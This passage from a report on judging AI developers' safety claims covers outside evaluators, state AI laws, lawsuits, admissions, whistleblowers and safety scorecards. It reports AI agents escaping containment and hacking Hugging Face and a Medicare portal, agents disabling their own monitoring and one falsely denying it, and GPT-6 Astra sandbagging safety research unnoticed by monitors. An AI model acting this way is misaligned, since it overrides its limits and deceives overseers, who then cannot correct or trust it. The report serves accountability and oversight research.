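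OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. They published the 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, which gave readers a second description of how the agents had cooperated and why. The investigators concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to learn how the software scoring their work operated.

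A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that OpenAI had apparently restricted its own employees' access to the model as well. If so, the investigators were not singled out, and a promise of "employee-like access" would give outside reviewers no more access than those employees had.

Neither assessment fits neatly on the four-level scale. The evaluators had direct evidence, as at level 2, but one assessment lasted three weeks and the other six days, and each covered a small part of the company's work. A reviewer who reads transcripts for six days can reach a firm conclusion about one incident but almost none about the next model, so a scorer should record the depth of a review separately from its breadth.

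### What the companies promised, and what they had done by December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei wrote that the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

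Anthropic was the first to act. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The team had six METR employees with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

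METR published one assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

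This review comes closer to level 2 than the others in time and access. But it examined the speed of Anthropic's progress, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR may have had good grounds for its estimate, but readers can't check most of them and have to decide how much to trust METR.

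SE Gyges doesn't trust METR in this role at all. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. The risk of losing access is the most serious objection. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors. METR's criticism of the August risk report shows that it will contradict Anthropic over wording. Nobody knows yet what either organization would do if METR found a much more serious problem.

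OpenAI's programme is newer and narrower. OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The evaluator Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, in a six-week pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

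Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge of "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Both are right about the wording, since OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The pilots could still produce good evidence on the questions they cover, but neither Transluce nor Apollo Research, whose team of six has four months, could have finished by early December.

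Under an unusual restriction in its terms, Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer says that the team often skips a check, and no record proves it, the public will hear about it only if OpenAI agrees. Some of the evaluators' best testimony therefore becomes company representations, which are what level-1 auditors rely on. The terms do let Apollo Research disclose that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". A scorer should look for these disclosures in Apollo Research's reports, since each one shows that OpenAI would not attest to something its staff said.

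### Terms that make an assessment more credible

Charnock and colleagues examine seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make: what to assess, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, what terms to agree on, what to publish, and who has to act on the findings.

One proposal is for outside evaluators to start with how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models stay aligned throughout training and use. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and should get anything else they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. They need access to systems as well as people and documents, because a document may describe a monitor that staff have since switched off, and an engineer may sincerely believe that it is still running.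 An evaluator with access to the monitor can check by sending test traffic through it.

A developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects good results. Regular visits reduce this problem but give staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits are harder to prepare for, but they take a lot of work to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to stay on site permanently, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants, with off-site evaluators checking their findings in case they grow too close to the developer.

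Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter, under the limits on redaction described earlier. It recommends that a senior employee be accountable for responding to the findings, that unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

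Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could reassure nervous developers by letting them withdraw before the evaluators publish, but this would badly damage the credibility of outside reviews. If developers commissioned ten reviews, five went badly, and the developers withdrew from four of those five, the public would see five good reviews and one bad one, even if all of them were honest. If such clauses exist, evaluators should at least be free to announce that a review began and that the developer ended it.

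### Secrets, embarrassment and cost

Developers worry that evaluators in their offices will overhear valuable secrets, including ones unrelated to the review. An evaluator's security may also be weaker than the developer's. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

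Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the developer can use the controls described earlier, keep evaluators away from unrelated work and screen what they take out. It can also bar them from joining a competitor for a period after the review. Under strict enough terms, evaluators may pose less risk in some respects than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival. This answers most of the objection, but it protects documents better than ideas, since evaluators will still remember a clever training method. Developers therefore have a fair case for limiting who sees their research plans, but a much weaker one for withholding the record of a release decision.

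Evaluators may also find something embarrassing or illegal, and a court can demand their records, as when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of such demands and to ask the court for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues think developers largely have to accept the remaining risk, since a review that could never find anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. They concede that voluntary reviews expose only the companies that volunteer, a disadvantage that compulsory audits would remove.

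The cost estimates may be too low for work on AI agents. In an investigation at OpenAI with six days on site, the AI-assisted analysis alone used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which is within Brundage and colleagues' range for an entire level-1 audit. Standard contracts and a company employee to coordinate the visit would save some money. Developers should also count the cost of problems a review might prevent. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to fix, because everyone who moves into a developer's office stops doing other evaluations.

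### Questions to ask about an outside review

Before giving a developer credit for an outside review, a scorer should ask these questions, as well as who paid for it.

| Question | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Which models, systems and dates did the reviewers cover? | Give credit for those only. If nobody will say, treat the review as a self-report. |
| Which conclusions rest on records and tests, and which on the company's statements? | Treat the company's statements as self-reports, even when an outsider repeats them. |
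| What did the reviewers ask for and not get? | Lower the score for an unjustified refusal. If the company had a good reason, record the practice as "not rated". |
| Who chose the scope, the sample and the timing? | If the company chose them, don't extend a good result to anything else. |
| Could the company stop the review or block the report after learning the results? | If so, ask how many reviews it has commissioned and how many it has published. |
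| Do the reviewers say whether the redactions affect their conclusions? | If they don't, give little weight to conclusions whose evidence is missing. |
| Has anyone outside the company confirmed that it fixed the problems? | Until someone has, the company's announcement of a fix is another self-report. |
| What has the company changed since the review? | Withdraw credit for any part that no longer matches what the reviewers saw. |

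A scorer could credit Anthropic with letting an outsider test part of its monitoring during METR's March 2026 exercise, and with fixing some of the weaknesses he found. The exercise would not support credit for how well staff respond to alarms, or for monitoring that Anthropic has rebuilt since.

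## Statements backed by legal penalties or made against the developer's interest

Most of what developers say about safety never gets an outside review, so a scorer often has only the developer's word. An undocumented statement deserves more weight if the developer could be fined for lying, because that risk gives it a reason to leave out false claims. An admission of failure also deserves more weight, because the developer had little reason to invent it.

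Suppose ten developers say that outsiders tested their latest model, and six of them are telling the truth. A scorer who believes any one claim has a 60% chance of being right. If a new law scares two of the four liars into dropping the claim, six of the remaining eight claims are true, and the chance rises to 75%. How many liars drop out depends on whether they expect to be caught and how severe the penalty would be.

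### What California's SB 53 makes costly

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, but the law mostly leaves the approach itself to the developer. A company whose framework says it seldom uses outside assessors would therefore still comply if it seldom used them.

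SB 53 makes a developer's own promises binding until the developer rewrites them. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new frontier model.

The law also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as official documents. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely repeated something false without checking it could still violate it. The section on fines covers only large developers, so smaller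 ones face no fine under the act for violating the ban.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Since large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If a developer skipped such an audit, claimed to have had one and faced a 10% chance of discovery, its expected fine would be at most $100,000. The expected fine could exceed the savings from skipping a $300,000 audit only if the chance of discovery were above 30%, and that threshold would be higher for a more expensive audit. Bad publicity and angry customers could cost the company much more than the fine, but that was also true before SB 53.

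The law is weakest at detecting violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits, but only from 2030, so that the young AI auditing industry had time to grow, according to the California Assembly analysis. Legislators later removed the audit requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amended bill. The law still requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, which may help investigators.

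### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), mostly copies California's law, including the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception, but developers must describe their practices "in detail" and fines for repeat violations go up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules on what developers report or publish, so New York could ask for better evidence later without passing another law.

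New York's original act barred developers from knowingly making misleading omissions as well as false statements, according to the National Law Review. The rewritten act doesn't mention omissions. A half-truth may still count as a misleading statement, but a developer that says nothing about a failed test is probably safer under the new wording.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require proof from large developers. Starting in 2028, they must each hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have followed their framework and met the act's other publication duties. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict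 note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed, name everyone who took part, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. A scorer could use such a report to answer most of the questions readers should ask about an outside review.

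The Illinois act's rules on independence are weaker. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. In Gujarat, auditors who worked on those terms reported far too many pollution readings as legal. The act doesn't require auditors to be assigned at random or a second auditor to check the first one's work. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has no agreed practices to audit against. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have run a formal audit.

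The public, the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general get a redacted copy within 30 days of the developer receiving the report. The act gives officials only this redacted version, even if they ask to see the report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist if a court orders the company to hand it over.

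In the European Union, the strongest requirements apply to companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Before putting a model on the market, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. An appendix quoted by Charnock and colleagues also requires them to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model unless, for example, it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators don't examine the company, as an Illinois auditor does, so a signatory could pass its outside tests while ignoring half of its framework.

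| | Practice required | Description required | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since 2026 | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Framework; summary of risk assessments for each new model | None routinely |
| New York, from 2027 | The same | The same, but the framework must go into detail | None yet, though the regulator can add reporting rules |
| Illinois, framework and audit from 2028 | The same, plus an annual audit | Much the same as California | Records shown to an auditor, whose redacted report is public |
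| EU code, signatories only | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | Framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office | Test results, mainly for the AI Office |

For now, a scorer in the United States can treat a specific statement about catastrophic risk as somewhat more credible than an ordinary press release, because lying about it is illegal in California. The extra credit should be small until someone starts checking such statements, and it shouldn't extend to hedged wording, which is hard to prove false.

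### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The most specific complaint under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework. In the new framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of their system cards mentioned the tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

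OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations.

Anyone can search the system cards and confirm that the tiers are missing, but it is harder to tell which rule, if any, OpenAI broke. If staff assigned the tiers and kept them private, OpenAI may have followed its framework but broken the separate duty to publish a summary of its results. If nobody assigned them, OpenAI broke the framework itself. Dated records of the tiers would show which happened. The Midas Project could make its case from public documents only because OpenAI had promised something specific, a number from one to three.

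California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office sued on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53.

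California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. If the state proves this, the case will show how little those assurances were worth without records. So far these are one side's allegations, written to win a lawsuit. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it was working on the problem and that the state was suing over something "every major AI lab" faces.

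In the complaint, the state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (reported in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power got mostly self-reports, at least in the first two months.

Earlier in November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Their filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents including a false report that an AI agent made to the Philadelphia police. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman,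 claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a developer broke its own framework, so nobody knows how strictly a judge would interpret "misleading" or "reasonable". The lawsuits may be most useful for the internal documents they force developers to disclose.

### Admissions

Courts have long given special treatment to statements that damage the person who makes them, because people seldom invent them. The same reasoning applies to developers. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A scorer can safely accept that those incidents happened, because OpenAI had little to gain from making them up and other people could contradict many of the details.

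The published list of 19 incidents may be incomplete. According to California's complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, and OpenAI may have found more cases in the intervening month, but the published count could be too low by a factor of four. Even 80 is a minimum because it can include only incidents OpenAI knows about, and the company says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

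The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal shows how late an admission can come. An OpenAI agent got into the portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it left the government uninformed for about three months. If it found out only in September, its monitoring had missed the breach for that long. A scorer should ask when staff first noticed the intrusion to determine which failing to record. Either way, anyone who scored OpenAI in August on the incidents it had admitted would have missed this one.

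The new reporting laws would probably not have helped. In all three states, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures someone, though an incident can also count if it causes catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects would therefore not count unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in that way. The reports are also exempt from public records laws, although California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. A first total of zero would be very weak evidence that developers rarely lose control of their agents.

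OpenAI's most damaging admission may be *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company couldn't find the exact cause.

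The admission is strong evidence that the model behaved this way on those tasks and that the monitors failed to detect it. It is much weaker evidence about how much of OpenAI's everyday safety research suffered, which could be more or less than the test tasks suggest. Because of the admission, a scorer should also require records for any OpenAI claim that its monitoring reliably catches misbehaviour, and for any safety result that depends on work Astra did unsupervised.

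When developers admit a failure, they usually explain it too, often in their own favour. In October, OpenAI described two cases of agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the agents' behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but conceded that it had no satisfying explanation. A scorer can accept that the agents weakened the monitoring and still treat the suggestion that this was "benign" as an ordinary self-report.

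Some admissions are less damaging to the developer than they seem. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face attack once the victim knew about it, so it deserves little credit for disclosing it. An account of models escaping containment may also impress investors with how capable they are. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of describing the attack in terms that evoked science fiction about rogue AI, and alleges that the real cause was OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Blaming the model can be more comfortable than blaming the managers who approved the test. A scorer should therefore give the most weight to an admission that was not about to come out anyway and that names a human mistake. The finding about Astra does fairly well on the first criterion, because outsiders would have struggled to discover it.

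A developer that admits more failures is not necessarily less safe. If one company publishes 19 incidents and another publishes none, the second may not be looking for them.

### Whistleblowers and leaked documents

An employee can report what a developer has left out. Whistleblowers have done this in other industries, and one prompted the settlement over MORSECORP's cybersecurity score. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing staff who report a breach of the act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

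SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who sees a falsified test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. Illinois has similar rules, according to Latham & Watkins. New York's original act also protected employees, but the rewritten version has no whistleblower section.

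Large developers in California also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. The quarterly briefings leave a record that an assessor can ask for. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly anonymised information about the reports that reach the state. Because this information won't name companies, an assessor can use it to judge whether these channels work across the industry but not to compare developers.

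Whistleblowers' accounts can also be biased or incomplete. Someone who lost an argument about a release may remember the decision as a cover-up, and someone on one team may not know that another team ran the missing test. A former employee may now work for a competitor. But staff who own shares in the company lose money if its reputation suffers. When one of them reports a problem anyway, the statement is against their interest and deserves extra weight for the same reason a company's confession does.

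A statement is also stronger evidence when the person describes something they witnessed. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Their opinion is worth hearing because they know the technology, but it is a forecast and doesn't show whether OpenAI ran a particular test. A statement such as "I was in the meeting on 4 March, and we approved the release before the results came in" would be much better evidence, because it gives an assessor a date, a list of witnesses and a document to ask for.

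Leaked documents are useful as evidence because they usually weren't written for the public. An engineer who emails a colleague that the biology tests aren't finished has no reason to flatter the company. But the leaker chooses which emails to pass on. Suppose a newspaper prints a message in which a manager proposes skipping the tests, and nobody leaks the reply, sent an hour later, in which the head of safety refuses. The story would be wrong even though the message is genuine. Because companies select their best documents and leakers tend to select the worst, a scorer learns more from a mix of the two than from twice as many of either. Before relying on a leak, the scorer should look for the rest of the thread and ask the company for it, since a company will usually be glad to share a reply that helps its case.

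Silence from staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and so is an unused internal reporting channel. Staff silence counts for a little more if many people would have known about a problem.

### Whether penalties make developers say less

A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A cautious lawyer might well agree, since an executive who doesn't discuss the subject in an interview can't make a false statement about it there.

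This could cancel the law's benefit. In the example of the ten developers, the law led two of the four liars to drop their claim. Suppose it also leads three of the six honest developers to drop theirs because their lawyers are nervous. Three true claims and two false ones remain, so a scorer who believes a claim is again right only 60% of the time, and there are half as many claims to read. A penalty makes statements more credible only if it deters a larger share of liars than of honest companies.

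SB 53's good-faith exception protects an honest company that checked its facts and still got something wrong, although it may not reassure company lawyers until a court has applied it. Large developers can't stay silent, because they have to publish a framework and report on each new model, but they can still be vague. New York's requirement for detail should make vagueness harder, depending on how firmly the regulator enforces it.

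OpenAI's experience is partial evidence against the objection that legal penalties make developers' promises vaguer. When the law required a framework, the company wrote one with numbered tiers and a category for loss of control, which was more specific on that risk than its voluntary document had been. But the Midas Project based its complaint on those tiers, and other developers will have noticed. If the next round of frameworks contains fewer numbers, the objection will look much stronger. A scorer can check by comparing each new framework with the one before it. If a precise promise has become a general one, the company should explain whether it still does what it originally promised.

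The Illinois audit avoids most of this problem. A developer faces a fine if it fails to have its practices audited, however little it has said about them in public, and it will have to show its records to the auditor, who must report on its internal controls. Vague wording will still help the developer to some extent, because the auditor judges compliance partly against a framework that the developer wrote.

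## How published scorecards treat unverified claims

Most people who rely on developers' safety claims see a grade that someone else worked out from documents such as frameworks, system cards and court filings, and few read those documents themselves. How far to trust the grade depends on what evidence the scorers accepted and how they treated companies that had published nothing.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers the widest range of safety topics. A team based at Stanford publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises that the US government began obtaining from AI companies in 2023. The website AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman.

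| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | White House study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Evidence | Public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks, survey answers | A report on one flagship model per company | What companies have made public |
| Who gathers it | The institute's staff, with material from other groups | Seven companies for themselves, the index team for the other six | The researchers |
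| Who grades | Seven outside reviewers | The index team | The researchers |
| What silence earns | Zero in one place, otherwise whatever the reviewer decides | No point | No credit |
| What the score measures | A mixture of promises, disclosures, practices and results | Disclosure | Conduct, as far as companies disclose it |

### From evidence to a grade in the AI Safety Index

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026 and arranged it in grading sheets for six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven reviewers, most of them professors, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer could give one indicator more weight than all the others combined. Staff averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic scored highest,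 with 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33 (F).

Some of this evidence doesn't depend on the companies' word. The current harms domain includes four sets of benchmark results and a record of publicly reported incidents, so a company can't do well there just by describing itself well. The safety frameworks domain, however, explicitly scores promises.

Grades for risk assessment are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute describes its focus there as "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", but its reviewers learn about the tests mainly from the developers' own system cards and survey answers. Because the institute "must assume official reports are truthful", a high grade means that a developer has described good testing. Yet one of its main findings is that, at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring messages differ so much from the companies'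 conduct that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That finding is also a reason to be wary of grades based on the companies' own accounts.

For three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the sheet on incident reporting lists only what the law requires, not what the companies did. The institute sensibly explains Chinese law so that reviewers don't mistake a lack of voluntary pledges for a lack of care. But a legal duty to report incidents is not evidence that any of the three has reported one.

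### How survey answers become evidence

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. The institute says it has 35 questions, but the printed form has 34. The institute deserves credit for publishing the full answers alongside the grading sheets, because outsiders could not otherwise have checked how staff transferred answers to the grading sheets or found the problems below.

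When the institute asked whether Z.ai had released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final round of safety evaluations, the company ticked yes. The grading sheet on dangerous capabilities presents this as a fact, then notes that Z.ai gave no details of the evaluations. Z.ai also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests. The yes answer seems to have done little for its grade, since it got an F for risk assessment.

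In the survey, Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model after testing but had documented all the changes. It contradicted this in a comment, explaining that the changes were very minor and that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. Staff copied the answer into the grading sheet and left out the comment. Reviewers also received the full survey, but one who relied on the sheet would have believed that the documentation was complete.

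OpenAI's printed answer to the same question is identical to Google DeepMind's, including the references to Google's models, but the grading sheet records that OpenAI released the version it tested. Somebody probably pasted Google DeepMind's answer into the wrong column. Readers can't tell from the published record what OpenAI said.

A second question asked how much of its safety framework each company had put into practice. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its framework, but the grading sheet lists it as "implementation in progress". Staff gave no reason for the difference. They may have doubted the claim or left an old entry in place. They accepted the answers of Anthropic and Meta, which both claimed to have "substantially implemented" their frameworks. The form asked companies that chose this option to say which parts were still missing and when they would be ready,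 but neither company's printed answer does so. A list of missing parts would have been the easiest thing for an outsider to check later.

The institute's own staff also scored the quality of whistleblowing policies, rating 29 features from 0 to 10. Google averaged 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. OpenAI has published its policy, so readers can compare its score with the text. Google has not, and its score rests on survey answers. In 2026 it answered only that nothing had changed since the previous year, so the details must come from an earlier survey. Z.ai gave the same answer but scored zero because the institute had no details from it. The index has a separate indicator for publishing the policy, which gives OpenAI some credit for openness, but readers can't tell from the two averages that only OpenAI's can be checked.

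It isn't always clear which model an answer concerns. The survey's section on outside testing was about each company's most capable public model, but it still listed OpenAI's as GPT-5 and Z.ai's as GLM-4.6. The grading sheets covered the newer GPT-5.5 and GLM-5. OpenAI named GPT-5.5 in its answer, but Z.ai said only that it had commissioned no tests, and staff entered this under GLM-5.

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the domain on information sharing. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, going from the worst to the best result on this indicator would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That is a small difference, but Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute elsewhere describes the statement as its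 own, so it is partly grading companies on whether they agree with it. Reviewers could ignore both indicators, but readers can't find out whether they did.

### What silence costs

The Future of Life Institute treats missing information in at least three ways. In its whistleblowing ratings, a feature with no information gets zero. All nine companies got zero on two features: a policy on how long to keep reports and when to delete them, and a secure system for documenting cases. The zeros probably mean that no company described these features publicly or in the survey, because it is hard to believe that Google and Meta, with their large legal departments, have neither.

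Elsewhere, staff wrote "Not Mentioned" and left the reviewers to decide what it meant, and the reviewers disagreed. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F, so the more generous reading can't have raised their grades much.

A "Not Mentioned" entry can also leave out relevant work that took place. All nine companies have that entry for independent review of their safety evaluations, but METR, an outside group, had published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Those reviews did not cover everything the indicator requires, and the column in the sheet concerns only one model, Claude Opus 4.7. They did examine some of Anthropic's reasoning about risk, yet one of the index's reviewers still criticised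 the company for its "minimal external footprint".

The institute may leave a subject out of its scoring when nearly every company is silent about it. For example, it does not score how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and looks instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks. This avoids guesswork, but it also means a company's score does not suffer if it says nothing about one of the most important safeguards, as long as its competitors say nothing either.

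Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight White House commitments. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average score was 17% and eleven companies got zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54%, close to the average of just over half across all companies and commitments. The low average on security thus comes almost entirely from companies that had disclosed nothing that earned credit. It is good evidence that those companies had not shown they were keeping their promise, but weak evidence that their models were easy to steal. OpenAI's overall score of 83%, the highest in the study, likewise measures how much of its promised conduct was visible from outside.

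### When disclosure is the thing being scored

Giving a developer zero for saying nothing is easier to defend in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores, for example, whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. A developer that says nothing has not disclosed them, so the scorer doesn't have to guess what happened in private.

The index began in October 2023 with ten developers, which averaged 37 on 100 indicators, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Six months later, fourteen developers averaged 58 on the same indicators. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell to 40. Training data and the computing power used for training were among the topics companies revealed least about.

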